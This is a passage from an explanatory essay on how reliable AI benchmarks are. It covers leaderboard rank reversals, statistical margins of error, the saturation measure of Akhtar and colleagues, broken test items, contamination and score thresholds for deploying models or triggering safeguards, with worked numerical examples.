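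A single dimension could also explain more of the variation in scores, 86% compared with 70% before. Some of what looks like a separate ability when released models are compared may therefore be a difference in how much the models had practised for each test.

These results restore much of Hardt's defence, but only for models that researchers can train, and many companies make it hard for outsiders to train their best models. The largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters. The smallest had 70 million, so many of the pairs differed greatly in size and were easy to order.

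### When the order does change

Some repairs to a benchmark change how models rank. Balepur and colleagues found that removing items with writing errors changed the ranking, while removing contaminated items or items with shortcuts did not. Chandak and colleagues also got a different ranking when models had to answer without seeing the answer options.

Errors are especially unlikely to cancel out when each developer tests its own model. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) describes coding results published in early September that put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. He doubts this ranking because the companies disclosed little about the tools, instructions and other settings behind each score. If one company gives its model better tools or more attempts, only that model's score rises.

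A combined ranking can change even if no score does. Suppose a leaderboard orders two models, A and B, by their average rank on three benchmarks. A beats B on two of them and B beats A on the third, so A is ahead. Then two weaker models join. They rank below both A and B on the first two benchmarks but between B and A on the third. A's average rank drops from 1.33 to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B is now ahead.

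| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B, before | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A, after | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B, after | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

B now leads, although neither model has changed. Hardt's essay reports that adding weak models can reorder the leaders on popular collections of benchmarks in this way. Averaging the scores themselves avoids this problem, but it gives more weight to benchmarks with widely spread scores than to those on which all models score about the same.

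Two benchmarks can rank models similarly overall and still disagree about which are best. In Zhu's data from Artificial Analysis, which tests all models with the same set-up, the Spearman correlation between pairs of benchmarks averaged 0.79, partly because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. If two benchmarks ranked 100 models identically except that one reversed the order of the top ten, their correlation would still be 0.998.

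### Leads of a point or two

Even a flawless benchmark cannot show which of two models is better if their scores are too close for the number of items. If a model scores *s* on *n* independent items, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For two models that score 82% and 80% on separate sets of 500 items, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points and the 95% margin is about ±5 points, so the 2-point lead could easily be luck.

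Giving both models the same items makes the comparison more precise, because only the items on which they differ affect it. Suppose the first model gets 30 of the 500 items right that the second gets wrong, and the second gets 20 right that the first gets wrong. The lead is again 2 points, but the margin of error falls to about 2.8 points, which is still too wide to tell which model is better.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it no longer reliably separates the top models and their scores are near the highest that seems achievable. To measure this, they divide the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error to get *R*, and calculate

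saturation = e<sup>−*R*²</sup>

The result is 1 if the top five models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. They class 0.7 or more as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined reached that level. The formula does not account for how close scores are to the maximum, so a hard benchmark on which the top five all score 30% would also rate as high.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to replace the number of items in each benchmark with its square root. Some benchmarks have a few dozen items and others hundreds of thousands, and they didn't want the largest to dominate. A benchmark with 10,000 items therefore counts as if it had 100. If its top-ranked and fifth-ranked models score 91% and 89%, the gap is nearly five standard errors by the ordinary formula and almost certainly real. With the square root, *R* is about 0.47, and the benchmark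 gets a saturation of 0.80.

The researchers sorted the benchmarks into five classes by saturation. When they used the actual number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, though most moved to a neighbouring one. The order from least to most saturated hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.92. Their measure is therefore better at ranking benchmarks than at showing how many are saturated.

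### What is left when models fail almost nothing?

Saturation may mean that models have mastered the task, but broken items make it harder to tell. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's items are broken and every model fails them. A model that solves 60% of the sound items fails 43% of the test, and broken items account for about one in nine of its failures. If a model solves 98% of the sound items, it fails only 6.9% of the test, but nearly three quarters of those failures are on broken items.

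When models solve nearly all the sound items, a few broken ones can decide which model ranks first. If 5% of the items are broken, a model that solves 99% of the sound items scores only about 1 point more than one that solves 98%. The weaker model takes the lead if it has memorised the faulty answers to a quarter of the broken items, which adds 1.25 points.

Akhtar and colleagues did not count how many of the remaining failures on saturated benchmarks come from broken items, but they cite SWE-bench Verified as a plateau caused partly by faulty tests. When the best published score was 80.9%, the leading model was failing about 95 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in 82 tasks. If the model failed all 82, they made up 86% of its failures. The real share was probably lower, since models pass some faulty tasks.

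*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, an older benchmark of handwritten digits. That is about 13 mistakes on 10,000 test images. A new method that made 11 would set a record, but two fewer mistakes would be very little evidence that it was better at reading handwriting.

### Ranking, progress and thresholds

How much a flaw matters depends on how someone uses the score. A buyer choosing between models can tolerate errors that all the models share, but needs the same test conditions for every candidate, similar exposure to the answers, and a lead larger than the margin of error. A broken answer key that lowers every model's score by 5 points is less of a problem than a judge that gives higher scores to one model's style.

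To measure progress over time, a benchmark has to get the size of the improvement right as well as the order of the models. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a test of tiny pictures in ten classes. An older model scored 93.5% on the original test and 85.2% on the new one, while the best model scored 98.4% and 95.5%. The best model came out ahead on both tests, but its lead was 4.9 points on the original and 10.3 on the new one.

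Errors in a benchmark distort a trend when they change over time, and many do. Test items spread across the internet after publication, and developers learn which tasks to practise. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models from before and after November 2023 by the best accuracy available at each level of computing power. Giving the models equal practice removed more than four fifths of the apparent improvement on both MMLU and GSM8K. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the result concerns how efficiently developers used computing power. It does not mean that the best models had hardly improved, because developers were also using much more computing power.

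Near the ceiling, broken items instead make progress look smaller than it is. Suppose that, on the test with 5% broken items, a new model fails 1% of the sound items and its predecessor failed 4%. The real failure rate has fallen by three quarters, but the measured rate falls only from 8.8% to about 6%, or by about a third. Replacing the benchmark restores room for improvement, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Artificial Analysis now lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, MATH-500 and AIME 2025 among its legacy tests, so anyone following progress over several years has to combine results from different benchmarks.

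A fixed threshold is reliable only if the score itself is right. Suppose a rule had allowed image recognition software into a product if it scored at least 75% on ImageNet. At least 30 of the models Recht and colleagues tested would have passed on the old images and none on the new ones, even though the two tests were built the same way and ranked the models almost identically.

Claims that a model has reached human level have the same weakness. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people to label the images and compared them with models up to 2020. On pictures of objects, the people were 4% more accurate than the best model on the original test and 11% more accurate on the rebuilt one. If a gap of up to 5% counts as human level, the best model reached it on the original test but not on the rebuilt one.

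Hardt's defence doesn't cover decisions that depend on whether a model reaches a fixed score. If scores always rise with ability, they rank models correctly however distorted they are, but the ability needed to reach a given score depends on the distortion. On the earlier made-up benchmark with 20% free passes and 10% broken items, a model needs a true ability of about 0.93 to score 0.85. If safeguards are meant to apply from an ability of 0.85 but are triggered by a score of 0.85, they will miss every model with an ability between 0.85 and about 0.93, even though the benchmark ranks those models correctly.

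A ranking can help testers decide whether a model is above a threshold if they already know that another model is. A new model that reliably outranks that one is probably above the threshold too. But someone must first have measured the other model's level in a different way, so a ranking can't identify the first model to cross the threshold.
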